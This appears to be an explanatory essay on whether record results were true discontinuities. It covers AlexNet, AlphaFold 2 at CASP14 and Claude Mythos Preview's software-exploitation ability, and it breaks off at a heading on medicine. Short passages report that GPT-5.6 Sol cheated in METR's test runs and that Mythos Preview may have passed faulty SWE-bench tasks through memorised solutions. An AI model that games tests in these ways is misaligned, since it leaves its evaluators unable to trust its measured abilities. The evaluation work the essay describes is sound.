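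According to a vision researcher who attended and had been one of the sceptics, everyone was impressed, but they disagreed about how general the result was. Some wondered whether the approach would also work for finding objects within a larger scene, and others whether it was too fragile for other groups to replicate. There was also a theoretical worry that the training method might miss a much better solution, because it is only guaranteed to find one that small adjustments can't improve. In this account, nobody disputed the score, and both sceptics and believers went back to their laboratories to investigate these questions.

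Replication was easier because the Toronto team had published its code. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, rebuilt AlexNet from its description and came within 0.1 percentage points of its reported error. This made it very unlikely that the original score came from a bug or undisclosed help. The replication used the same photographs, so it did not show that the method would work on other problems. Ross Girshick and colleagues provided evidence that it would when they adapted the network to locate objects and set a new record on PASCAL VOC, a separate benchmark that vision researchers had long used.

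The next two contests were a broader test, because many teams with no stake in AlexNet took part. Most entries in 2013 used convolutional networks, and Zeiler won under the name Clarifai with an error of 11.7%. In 2014 Google won with 6.7%, and a group from Oxford came second with 7.3%. The Oxford group had come third in 2012 with hand-designed features and had since switched to convolutional networks. Krizhevsky and colleagues write that by 2015 the error of such networks had fallen by a further factor of three since their entry and was close to that of humans.

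### Three, four or six years early

AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* compares AlexNet with the winners of the two earlier contests. The lowest error rate was 28.2% in 2010, 25.8% in 2011 and 16.4% in 2012, so it fell by 2.4 percentage points in the first year and 9.4 in the second. At the earlier pace, a 9.4-point drop would have taken about four years instead of one, which puts AlexNet about three years ahead of the trend.

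But a percentage point may not be a good unit of progress. Cutting the error rate from 50% to 49% is probably much easier than cutting it from 2% to 1%. AI Impacts therefore tried two other scales that it considers more plausible. On a logarithmic scale, every halving of the error rate counts as the same amount of progress. The other scale is the reciprocal of the error rate, which is the average number of photographs a program classifies per mistake. That number was about 3.5 in 2010, 3.9 in 2011 and 6.1 in 2012.

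| Scale | Progress, 2010 to 2011 | Progress, 2011 to 2012 | Years early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate, in percentage points | 2.4 | 9.4 | 3 |
| Logarithm of the error rate, in halvings | 0.13 | 0.65 | 4 |
| Photographs per mistake | 0.33 | 2.22 | 6 |

With the 15.3% entry instead, the answers are about three, five and seven years, so AlexNet falls below ten years with either entry.

A more serious problem is that the trend covers only one year of change, because it rests on two earlier winners, the minimum AI Impacts accepts. If the 2011 winner had scored 27.2% instead of 25.8%, the same calculation would put AlexNet nearly ten years early, even with progress measured in percentage points. A difference of 1.4 points could easily arise for reasons unrelated to the field's general pace, especially as the organisers collected new test photographs each year.

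The results on the 2010 photographs allow a check that avoids this last difficulty. The best error rate on those photographs fell from 28.2% to 25.7% in 2011, and then to 17.0% with AlexNet. Depending on the scale used, this puts AlexNet between two and a half and five years ahead of the earlier trend. That agrees well with AI Impacts' figures, though the trend again rests on a single earlier step.

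The contest also left little room for a larger discontinuity. Measured in percentage points, even a program that made no mistakes in 2012 would have been slightly less than ten years early. The other two scales have no such limit, but a ten-year discontinuity would have required an error of about 9.7% on the logarithmic scale or 13.3% on the reciprocal one. AlexNet fell short of ten years mostly because the error had fallen so quickly from 2010 to 2011 and there was so little of it left to remove. Its falling short is therefore weak evidence that it was an ordinary advance.

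### How a small discontinuity changed the field

Researchers decide whether to change methods based more on what they expect from the alternatives than on how early a result came. In 2012 the best program with hand-designed features had an error of 26.2%, slightly worse than the 2011 winner's 25.8%. The two figures come from different photographs, so they do not prove that the older approach had stalled, but they gave researchers little reason to stay with it. AlexNet had a large lead and an obvious way to extend it, since bigger networks and longer training had kept improving its results.

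The later winners suggest that AlexNet's main effect was to speed up progress. The lowest error rate fell by 9% from the previous year in 2011, 36% in 2012 with AlexNet, 29% in 2013 and 43% in 2014, a proportionally larger drop than AlexNet's. The ceramic superconductor of 1986 also mattered mainly for the faster progress that followed it.

Someone who accepted AlexNet's score but expected the error to go back to falling by 9% a year would have predicted an error of about 14% for 2014, more than twice the winner's.

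## How was AlphaFold 2's result at CASP14 shown to be real?

In 2020, AlphaFold 2 was tested on proteins whose structures nobody had published, and the assessors did not know whose entries they were grading. Some assessors still suspected cheating. That suspicion became hard to sustain when a laboratory used an AlphaFold 2 model to solve a structure it had failed to solve for almost ten years. It is much less certain how many years early the result came.

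### Predicting the shape of a protein

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular three-dimensional shape. The shape largely determines what the protein does, but finding it by experiment can take years. By 2020, laboratories had worked out about 170,000 structures, while biologists knew of more than 200 million proteins. The order of the amino acids is far easier to find because it can be read from the gene. That order determines the shape, so researchers had been trying for half a century to compute the shape from the order.

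In the early 1990s, several methods seemed to predict protein structures successfully. According to *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, 2021), some of these successes may have been "postdiction", in which the predictors already knew the structure. John Moult of the University of Maryland and other scientists therefore started the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP) in 1994, a blind test held every two years.

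CASP's main score is GDT_TS, or GDT for short. A program lays the predicted structure over the experimental one and compares the position of one carbon atom, the alpha carbon, in each amino acid. It finds the percentage of these atoms that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of the correct position, and averages the four percentages:

GDT = (P1 + P2 + P4 + P8) ÷ 4

An ångström (Å) is a ten-millionth of a millimetre, and neighbouring alpha carbons in a chain are about 3.8 Å apart. If 60% of the atoms are within 1 Å, 80% within 2 Å, 90% within 4 Å and all of them within 8 Å, the score is the average, 82.5. Very roughly, a random model scores 20 and a model with the right overall fold scores 50. Above 80, the finer details start to be correct too. Moult regards models that score above 90 as comparable to experimental results.

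### The record before 2020, and the jump

At the first CASP, predictions were essentially random for the hardest targets, which are proteins with no detectable relative of known structure. For other targets, predictors could use a relative's structure as a template. They became better at finding distant relatives over the next few rounds, but progress largely stopped after 2002 and resumed in 2016.

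Progress in predicting protein structures resumed because of evidence from evolution. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often goes with a mutation in the other, since otherwise they might no longer fit together. A program can therefore compare many related sequences to predict which pairs touch. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2021) report in *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)* that the accuracy of these predictions stayed at around 20% until 2014. It reached almost 50% in 2016 with better statistics, and around 70% in 2018 with neural networks.

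The best scores on the hardest targets rose from about 40 to about 60 between 2016 and 2018. The first AlphaFold, made by Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, won in 2018. It had a larger lead than most earlier winners, but it produced the best model for only about a third of the targets.

AlphaFold 2 was a new design. The first AlphaFold predicted the distances between amino acids, and a separate procedure then searched for a structure that fitted them. AlphaFold 2 produced the structure directly, so DeepMind could train the whole network to make the final shape accurate. It also used the sequences of related proteins directly, instead of the summary statistics that earlier programs used. It refined its answer by passing it through the network repeatedly.

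AlphaFold 2's median GDT score at CASP14 was 92.4 out of 100. On the hardest targets its median was 87, which was 25 points above the next best predictions. Other groups beat it on only four targets. CASP ranks groups by adding up their z-scores, which measure how many standard deviations a model is above the average entry for the same target. *Applying and improving AlphaFold at CASP14* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) gives a total of 244.0 for AlphaFold 2 and 90.8 for the runner-up. A z-score only compares a group with its rivals, so a group could have a high total with poor models if everyone else's were worse. The GDT scores rule that out here because they compare each model with the experimental structure.

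The CASP14 proteins were unusually hard, so an easy set does not explain AlphaFold 2's high scores. Oxford Protein Informatics Group's *CASP14* (2020), an account by a doctoral student who attended the conference, reports that the assessors compared the targets with known structures and found them the most difficult so far. Even an easy set would not have explained AlphaFold 2's lead over the other groups.

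### How many years early was it?

A rough calculation with AI Impacts' formula puts AlphaFold 2 about 14 years ahead of the earlier trend on the hardest targets. The record on those targets was about 20 in 1994, 40 in 2016 and 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 scored 87 in 2020. Between 1994 and 2018 the record rose by 40 points, or 1.67 points a year. At that rate, the next 27 points would have taken about 16 years instead of two.

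If the trend is measured from 2016, however, the record was already rising by ten points a year, and AlphaFold 2 arrived less than a year ahead of that trend. The choice of unit also matters, as it did for AlexNet, so the last column below shows how many times the gap between the score and 100 halved.

| Period used for the earlier trend | Years early, counting points | Years early, counting halvings of the gap |
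|---|---|---|
| 1994 to 2016 | 28 | 84 |
| 1994 to 2018 | 14 | 37 |
| 2016 to 2018 | 1 | 4 |

The first row is the least reasonable because it leaves out a speed-up that everyone in the field had seen by 2020. The last row is probably closest to the pace at the time, but it rests on a single step, as the trend before AlexNet did. All the inputs are round numbers. AlphaFold 2 may have been a discontinuity of more than ten years, but the data are too uneven to call that result robust.

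Forecasts also show how surprising the result was. Mohammed AlQuraishi, who also builds programs that predict protein structures, had written in 2018 that a median score between 70 and 90 was about four years away. He recalls in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (2020) that he did not expect most targets to pass 90 until the late 2020s. By that forecast, the result was about eight years early. The second forecast was unpublished and relies on his memory, but it came from a specialist who already knew about the speed-up in 2018. He considers AlexNet's advance incremental by comparison, and says AlphaFold 2 was more like having 2020's ImageNet accuracies in 2012.

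### How CASP kept the answers from the entrants

CASP14 worked as follows:

1. Laboratories offered proteins whose structures they had solved but not released, or expected to solve soon. Alexander, Lepore and colleagues (2021), in *Target highlights in CASP14*, count 65 proteins and complexes from 39 groups in 15 countries.
2. The organisers released only the amino acid sequences. Research groups typically had three weeks to return up to five models of each target, and automatic servers had 72 hours.
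3. The organisers cancelled a target if its structure leaked or was not ready in time. They cancelled eight in 2020 because the laboratories had not solved them. According to *Target highlights in CASP13*, they had also cancelled eight in 2018, for one reason or the other.
4. Independent assessors received the models under group numbers and computed the rankings before they learned the names. AlphaFold 2 was group 427.
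5. CASP published all the models, so no group could hide its failures.

After the conference, some scientists on a mailing list for crystallographers doubted the result because no journal had reviewed it. Randy Read, a Cambridge crystallographer who had twice been a CASP assessor, answered them in a message quoted by Leonid Sazanov (2020). He considered CASP's scrutiny much more rigorous than the review most papers receive. A protein would probably be dropped from the test if even a tweet had shown the rough path of its backbone, and sometimes the experimenters did not know the structure themselves when the predictions arrived. The assessors spent months inspecting the models without knowing which group had made them. Read concluded that DeepMind had no more opportunity than any other group to cheat, report selectively or game the test.

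This is a good argument against ordinary exploits, but it doesn't rule out theft. Many of the structures were already on someone's computer, and experimenters discuss their work by email. Read admitted that when DeepMind won in 2018, he and others had half-joked about whether it had been mining Gmail.

Human expertise could also have explained the result, since DeepMind had entered the category that allows people to adjust the models. Jumper and colleagues report that DeepMind's researchers intervened significantly on only three targets, which raised the average score by 1.14 points. By the end of CASP14, DeepMind had an automated program that did almost exactly as well without such help.

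### Lupas's unsolved protein

The assessors discussed the models at an online meeting in August 2020, before they knew who group 427 was. One of them, Nick Grishin, said that "either this group is close to solving the folding problem or they cheated somehow".

Another assessor, Andrei Lupas of the Max Planck Institute for Developmental Biology in Tübingen, suggested a test. His laboratory had X-ray data for Af1503, a membrane protein from an archaeon (a single-celled organism distinct from bacteria), and had been trying to work out the protein's structure for almost ten years.

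The difficulty was a common one in crystallography. X-rays passing through a protein crystal scatter into a pattern of spots. To calculate where the atoms are, a crystallographer needs the strength of each scattered wave and its phase, which describes how its peaks line up with those of the other waves, but the detector records only the strength. One way to recover the phases is molecular replacement. The crystallographer takes a model that resembles the protein, searches for the position in the crystal where it best explains the measured spots, and calculates approximate phases from it. These phases give a map of the protein that can be improved in steps if the model is good enough, but the search usually fails with a poor model.

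The organisers made the protein Af1503 a CASP target, and Lupas's group readily solved its structure with AlphaFold 2's models. Fitting the data took about half an hour. Once the structure was known, AlphaFold 2's model scored around 80 and the next best around 55. The other groups' models often had the right overall shape but too many local errors to be very useful for molecular replacement. Kryshtafovych (2020) notes in *Excited experimentalists session* that even a model of the same protein from NMR, another experimental method, had not helped.

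This is much stronger evidence than another high score would have been, because there was no known structure to copy. Even if DeepMind had obtained Lupas's data, it would still have had to solve a problem that his laboratory had failed to solve for years. The test also did not depend on GDT or on anyone's judgement of the models, since a model had to fit measurements that had not been used to make it.

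A known weakness of molecular replacement is that the phases come partly from the model, so the resulting map can resemble the model even where the model is wrong. Results from a second protein, FoxB, ease this concern. Henning Tidow's group in Hamburg had measured some of FoxB's phases in a separate experiment and built 60 to 70% of its backbone, but had then been stuck for a year. The group tried more than 30 models from CASP's automatic servers without success before AlphaFold 2's model worked, according to *Computational models in the service of X-ray and cryo-EM structure determination* (Kryshtafovych, Moult and colleagues, 2021). The finished map shows two iron-containing haem groups that were absent from AlphaFold 2's model and would not have appeared if the map had only reproduced that model.

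The organisers supplied AlphaFold 2 models for seven unsolved targets, and laboratories used them to solve four. The other three seem to have stayed unsolved because the data were poor. A later analysis found that other groups' models would also have worked in some cases, so not all of these successes required AlphaFold 2's accuracy. In earlier rounds, however, such successes had been rare.

Osnat Herzberg's laboratory in Maryland had already solved the structure of its target, part of a virus that infects bacteria. AlphaFold 2's model differed from her structure on which of two prolines, a type of amino acid, had an uncommon bend. When she checked, the model was right, and correcting her structure moved 20 amino acids two places along the chain. A prediction copied from her original structure would have contained the same mistake.

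### Doubts about what the score meant

Some scientists accepted that DeepMind had earned its scores but questioned whether a GDT score above 90 meant experimental accuracy. Sazanov, a structural biologist in Austria, noticed that some models scoring above 90 had a root-mean-square deviation (RMSD) of more than 3 Å. RMSD is the square root of the atoms' average squared error, so a few large errors can raise it sharply. If 95 atoms out of 100 are off by 0.5 Å and the other five by 15 Å, the GDT score is 95 but the RMSD is 3.4 Å.

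Another crystallographer, Tristan Croll, replied with a real example in which GDT was the fairer measure. One model had a GDT score of 93.1 and an RMSD of 3.68 Å, but without the tail of the chain the RMSD fell to 0.79 Å. The tail was flexible, and he attributed its experimental shape to contact with neighbouring molecules in the crystal.

Sazanov then asked about side chains, the parts in which amino acids differ. GDT uses only alpha carbons, and Croll agreed that a model could in principle score well and be wrong in every other respect. Most of AlphaFold 2's models were still accurate with all atoms included. By AlQuraishi's figures, half had an all-atom RMSD below 2.1 Å, and three-quarters were below 3 Å.

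Sazanov still thought this was not quite the experimental level, and some evidence supported him. Read (2020) wrote in *alpha-Fold 2?* that repeated experiments on the same protein tend to differ by 0.4 to 0.8 Å, and that Moult might have been exaggerating when he called the models "on par with experimental results". AlphaFold 2's median RMSD was 1.6 Å even when only alpha carbons were counted. Moult's description probably fits the rigid core of most of the proteins better than it fits whole models.

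Some of the disagreement, however, came from the experiments. AlphaFold 2 scored very low on one target whose structure came from NMR. Outside researchers went back to the original measurements and found that AlphaFold 2's model fitted them better than the experimenters' own structure did. After they recalculated the structure, the model scored 89 against it.

Protein complexes were a more serious limit. Many proteins work only in combination with others, and neighbours can change a protein's shape. AlphaFold 2 scored about 50, one of its worst results, on a piece of a bacterial flagellum in which dozens of copies interlock. The entrants had not been told how the copies fitted together. CASP's *Artificial intelligence solution to a 50-year-old science challenge could ‘revolutionise’ medical research* (2020) calls the problem "largely solved for single proteins" and describes complexes as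 a next frontier.

The word "solved" was also controversial. One objection was that AlphaFold 2 relied on related sequences, whereas a real protein folds without them. The CASP14 organisers replied that its accuracy on the hardest targets did not fall when fewer related sequences were available. This is only a partial answer, because accuracy did fall in DeepMind's larger tests when there were fewer than about 30 sequences, though some models based on a single sequence were still highly accurate.

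The other objection was that AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's final shape without explaining how the chain reaches it. Some researchers believed that a protein needs a specially evolved folding pathway, so a solution to the folding problem would have to include one. The organisers pointed out that many artificial proteins fold even though nobody designed a pathway for them. That weakens the case for requiring a pathway, but it doesn't explain how folding happens. AlQuraishi considers the process of folding a separate problem that remains open. Lupas and colleagues regard some of the objections as semantic, but they also say that AlphaFold 2 was not the last step towards solving the folding problem. CASP had only ever tested structure prediction, so these objections limit what AlphaFold 2 can be said to have solved but don't cast doubt on its result.

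### After the code was released

For several months, outsiders had to accept the result without being able to repeat it. AlQuraishi complained that DeepMind's conference talk gave almost no detail and fell short of the standards of academic communication, and Read agreed that the company should have been more forthcoming. But he did not doubt that the results were real.

DeepMind released the program and a full description of its method in July 2021. By then David Baker's group at the University of Washington had built its own deep-learning system and reported similar accuracy. This made it less likely that AlphaFold 2's success depended on something DeepMind was hiding.

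Laboratories soon used AlphaFold 2 on their own problems. *Activity and Crystal Structure of the Adherent-Invasive Escherichia coli Tle3/Tli3 T6SS Effector/Immunity* reports the structure of a complex of two bacterial proteins, solved after the program revived a stalled project. Keegan, Simpkin and Rigden (2024), in *The success rate of processed predicted models in molecular replacement*, tested a large set of structures for which the original researchers had obtained phases by experiment. With AlphaFold 2 and other methods, they could solve all but 3% by molecular replacement. The models still need checking. Hryc and Baker (2022), in *AlphaFold2 and CryoEM*, compared AlphaFold 2's predictions with maps from electron microscopes and found them reasonably accurate, but warned that the program can produce incorrect structures.

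CASP changed its categories in response. *New prediction categories in CASP15* reports that the organisers dropped three for 2022, including predicting which amino acids touch, and added new ones such as RNA structure. Scores for protein complexes rose enormously that year as entrants adapted AlphaFold's methods to them. RNA structure proved much harder to predict, and by 2024 deep learning was still no better at it than older methods.

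Accuracy on single proteins has improved only slightly since 2020. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2025), in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, attribute this to uncertainty in the experiments, which leaves little room for predictions to agree with them more closely. Their report on the 2024 round also shows that ColabFold, a public server that runs AlphaFold 2, had the same median score on that year's proteins as the newer AlphaFold 3, although it produced more poor models.

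## Was Claude Mythos Preview a jump, and why did observers disagree?

Claude Mythos Preview, a language model that Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, was probably a real jump in one skill, turning known software flaws into working attacks. In that skill, it was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, according to the best available estimate. It is much less clear that the model was unusually good at finding flaws, and in general ability it was probably only a month or two ahead. Observers disagreed mainly because some of them had results for an early version of the model, and because several benchmarks had become too easy to show the difference.

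### What Anthropic claimed and what sceptics replied

Anthropic, an American AI company, considered the model too dangerous for general release. It instead gave access to selected companies and open-source developers through Project Glasswing, a programme with up to $100 million in free credits for finding and repairing flaws in important software. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported that the model could find and use previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. They work at Anthropic and acknowledged that outsiders would find some of the claims hard to verify, because more than 99% of the flaws were still unrepaired and publishing the details would have been irresponsible.

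Their most striking measurement used flaws in the Firefox browser that its makers had already fixed. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous leading model, turned them into working attacks twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times.

That does not make it ninety times as capable, because an attack works only if every step works. If an attack has ten steps, a model that gets each step right 60% of the time will complete about 0.6% of its attacks, and one that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete about 35%, so a moderate improvement at every step can look like a sudden new ability.

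The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found a similar pattern on The Last Ones, a simulated company network where a complete attack takes 32 steps. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, which no earlier model had done. The average number of steps completed rose less sharply, from 16 for Opus 4.6 to 22 for Mythos Preview. About a month after the announcement, the sceptical essay *How good is Mythos?* pointed out that Opus 4.6 had reached 28 steps in its best attempt.

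The essay pooled the public results on computer security and estimated that Mythos Preview was 0.75 months ahead of trend, or 2.6 months at the optimistic end. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had released to the public, was 1.36 months ahead and several times cheaper to run. If anyone could already buy a model just as good, Anthropic's alarm seemed exaggerated.

### How Epoch AI arrived at seven months

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, reached a different conclusion in June. Its *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen security benchmarks, most of which test the ability to write attacks, into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

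A plain average of the scores would not work as an index, because benchmarks differ in difficulty and few models have taken all of them. Epoch's indices instead treat a score as the result of a model's ability and a test's difficulty. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the formula for a similar index of mathematics problems:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (ability − difficulty)))

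When a model's ability equals a question's difficulty, its chance of answering correctly is 50%. The number *a* describes how sharply a question separates strong models from weak ones. A computer searches for the abilities, difficulties and values of *a* that best fit the known scores. This lets us compare two models that were tested on different benchmarks, as long as enough other models link those benchmarks.

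Epoch then measured each model's lead in months against a straight line through the earlier models' scores, much as AI Impacts measures discontinuities in years. Mythos Preview's lead was seven months, far below AI Impacts' ten-year threshold. But this was still a large step for one model, because the trend covered only about fifteen months and the lead was worth nearly half of the progress in that period.

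The estimate has weak points. Much of the lead comes from AISI's simulated networks, a benchmark Anthropic created itself, and two newer benchmarks, ExploitBench and ExploitGym. Epoch had to estimate the highest attainable score on ExploitGym, because some of the software flaws in it can't lead to the kind of attack the benchmark requires. Epoch chose 65% and found that any figure from 50% upwards made little difference. The lower end of the interval is only three months, so the lead may have been much smaller than the headline figure.

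### An early version and tests that were too easy

Anthropic had given testers two versions of Mythos Preview, and AISI's April results came from an early one. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that this version and GPT-5.5 both averaged around 22 steps on The Last Ones, so sceptics were right that the two were close. Project Glasswing's members received a stronger version.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports later tests of a newer version of Mythos Preview. It completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, against 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5. In 3 of 10 attempts it also completed a second simulated network, Cooling Tower, which no other model had completed. With only ten attempts each, two equally good models would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time. But the newer version did better on both networks, which agrees with Epoch's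 index.

Saturation also hid part of the gap, as Epoch's formula shows. With a set to 1, raising a model's ability from 3 to 4 lifts its score from 95% to 98% on a benchmark of difficulty 0, but from 27% to 50% on a benchmark of difficulty 4. Someone who looked only at the easier benchmark would see almost no progress.

Observers disagree about whether CyberGym, a benchmark of 1,507 past software flaws, was saturated. Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%. *How good is Mythos?* treated CyberGym as unsaturated and called it the strongest evidence against a large jump. Epoch suspects that it was essentially saturated. About 5% of the flaws have descriptions that are too vague, and the instructions do not make clear that a model must crash the program through the particular flaw described. Anthropic reported that leading models cause a crash more than 95% of the time if any flaw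 counts. If Epoch is right, both models were close to the highest score they could fairly get, and the small gap between them is weak evidence about which was better.

AISI ran into the same limit with its shorter security tasks. Mythos Preview solved the six longest every time. GPT-5.5 solved five of those six every time, and solved the sixth every time once AISI removed a cap on how much text the model could process. The tasks could show that both models were strong, but not how far apart they were.

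Faults in a benchmark can also exaggerate a lead. On SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 software tasks, Mythos Preview scored 93.9%. *How good is Mythos?* puts that ten months ahead of trend, the largest lead in the essay. But OpenAI had already found serious faults in at least 82 of the tasks, such as checks that reject correct solutions. The model must have passed more than half of the faulty tasks to score 93.9%, perhaps because it had memorised some solutions during training. Anthropic denied that memorisation was the main explanation for the model's gains, but this lead is still probably the least trustworthy in the essay.

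### A better model or a bigger search?

Finding a flaw and turning it into an attack are different skills, and the evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. Epoch's count of serious flaws recorded for 21 notable organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May, just after Project Glasswing began.

Those organisations also had much more money for the search. With the same credits, an older model might have found many of the same flaws, so the rise reflects both the model and the spending. Reports from Glasswing's members don't separate the two either. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, wrote that three weeks with leading models matched a year of manual testing, but it was using OpenAI's models as well. Epoch cautions that the members are not neutral, because Anthropic gave them free credits.

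AISLE, a security startup, claims that some small, freely available models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased. This suggests that the necessary knowledge was already common. But recognising a flaw is probably easier than finding it in a large program, so AISLE's claim doesn't show that a small model would have found the same flaws unaided.

Curl, a widely used code library, is a more direct test. Its maintainers had reportedly already used several AI scanners. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found more problems, or more advanced ones, than earlier tools had. Epoch concludes that AI was already very good at finding flaws. That is probably true, but curl is a poor place to look for a jump. If earlier tools had removed nearly all the flaws, even a far better model would have found few, just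 as it would gain few points on a saturated benchmark.

A fairer comparison gives each model the same number of attempts, as Carlini and colleagues did with one run at each of about 7,000 starting points in open-source software. Opus 4.6 caused roughly 250 to 275 crashes at the two mildest of five severity levels, and Mythos Preview caused 595. At the most severe level, where the attacker takes complete control of what the program does next, Opus 4.6 never succeeded and Mythos Preview succeeded ten times. A later version of this test, which Epoch cites, shows a smaller difference: Mythos Preview caused a crash 76.7% of the time, against 61.5% for Claude Opus 4.8, a successor to Opus 4.6. Both comparisons, which are Anthropic's own, suggest a moderate improvement in finding flaws and a much larger one in using them.

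Epoch thinks the practical gain in finding flaws came mostly from fewer false alarms and better judgement about which flaws were serious, since both save human effort. A model that can write a working attack can prove that a flaw is real. Epoch cites curl's maintainers in support, but that example is unconvincing because it involved four false alarms for one real flaw.

### METR's estimate of at least 16 hours

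A chart from METR, a research non-profit that tests how well AI systems work on their own, prompted a separate argument. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains METR's measure, the 50% time horizon. METR first estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, usually by paying people to do it. It then runs the model on every task and fits a curve showing how the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve passes 50%. It measures the difficulty of the work, not how long the model runs.

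METR tested an early version of Mythos Preview in March 2026 and estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that only 5 of the 228 tasks were at least 16 hours long and METR warned against precise comparisons or extrapolations in this range. The lengths of the long tasks are also uncertain. When METR (2026) introduced this set of tasks, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 that take eight hours or more, and most of the other lengths were estimates.

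Some people took the result as a sign of runaway progress. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of claims about AI, replied in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the tasks cover only software work and that a 50% success rate is too low for reliable use. Both points limit what the chart can show about replacing human workers, but they don't show whether the model was a jump, because METR held earlier models to the same standard.

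METR's estimate of 16 hours for Mythos Preview is almost exactly on trend. Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours two months earlier. AISI calculates from METR's data that time horizons had been doubling every 4.2 months at 80% reliability, and METR says the 50% trend is very similar. At that rate, 12 hours would have grown to about 17. But the low end of METR's interval for Mythos Preview would put it about four months behind the trend, and the high end about seven months ahead. The estimate for Opus 4.6 is at least as uncertain, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours, according to Understanding AI.

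On the day of the announcement, *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, 2026) had predicted a 16-hour time horizon from the relationship between other models' general scores and their time horizons. The match with METR's figure supports the view that nothing unusual had happened on this measure. But METR's figure is a minimum from a test that had nearly run out of hard tasks, so the match may be partly luck.

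### One jump or a faster trend?

After a jump, progress may return to its old rate. In an acceleration, the rate rises, so later results move further and further above the old trend. One surprising model lies above the old trend in either case, so it isn't enough to tell which has happened.

AI progress had already accelerated before Mythos Preview. The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, combines benchmarks from many fields into a measure of general ability. Epoch AI found that the best score on the index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, and that METR's time horizons began growing 40% faster that October. These changes roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

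To test this, Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier part of each of four series, then checked how well each curve predicted the following six months. On three of the four, separate straight lines for reasoning models and for all other models predicted best. The reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast, so their arrival was both a jump and an acceleration. The fourth series, from a set of unusual programming tasks called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. The other three focus heavily on mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers, so progress elsewhere may not have accelerated as much.

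As with AlphaFold 2, the size of a lead depends on the period used to calculate the trend. Epoch AI later estimated the pace at 14 ECI points a year for reasoning models and 6 for other models. A model seven points above the trend line would be six months ahead at the first rate and 14 months ahead at the second.

The dispute over Mythos Preview's general ability also depends on which trend the model is compared with. On Anthropic's own version of the ECI, it was five to seven months ahead of the trend of the company's earlier models. A company that is catching up with its rivals can beat its own trend without setting an unusual record. Todd asked in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* whether the model broke the post-2024 trend. Epoch had not yet published an official score, but outsiders had made estimates. *How good is Mythos?* estimated 160.4 or 161.5 points, depending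 on the benchmarks included, which is one or two months ahead of the trend for all companies.

| Ability | Source | Months ahead | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security, mostly the early version | *How good is Mythos?* | 0.75 | up to 2.6 |
| Security, version given to partners | Epoch AI | 7 | 3 to 13 |
| General, Anthropic's models only | *How good is Mythos?*, from Anthropic's chart | 5 to 7 | not given |
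| General, all companies | *How good is Mythos?* | 1 to 2 | −1 to 4.5 |

A lead of one or two months on the ECI is too small to mean much, given the uncertainty in the scores. Epoch's uncertainty interval for Gemini 3 Pro, a leading Google model of late 2025, was almost seven points wide, or about six months of progress at the current rate. Mythos Preview's score on Anthropic's index was also less certain because most of the benchmarks in the index were too easy for the model, according to a summary titled *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*.

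There is some evidence of a second acceleration in computer security. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of security tasks that models could complete was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both went well beyond even the faster trend. Two rival companies are more likely to have followed the same, still faster trend than to have made separate one-off breakthroughs within weeks of each other. AISI said it was unclear which had happened, and its tasks were by then too easy to measure either model precisely.

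METR's next results did little to settle the matter. In June it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got a time horizon of 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the runs in which the model cheated. METR (2026) considered none of these figures robust, and judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art.

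Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June, was only modestly better than Mythos Preview at security tasks. On CyScenarioBench, where a model has to carry out a complete simulated attack, it scored 36.7%, compared with 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 16.6% for Opus 4.8. This modest improvement over two months fits a single jump followed by ordinary progress better than a new, much steeper trend, but two models from one company are too few to rule out the steeper trend.

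## How often do the largest claimed results turn out to be wrong?

The most careful counts come from medicine, where only about one in eleven very large effects was still very large and well supported after researchers added the results of other trials. Most of the others shrank, which does not make them false. Ron Kohavi, who worked on online experiments at Microsoft and Airbnb, estimates that about nine in ten of the extreme results he questioned there were invalid. Nobody seems to have made a comparable count for AI records. A larger claim is less likely to be true only in fields where errors produce huge numbers more readily than real advances do.

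### Very large effects in medicine

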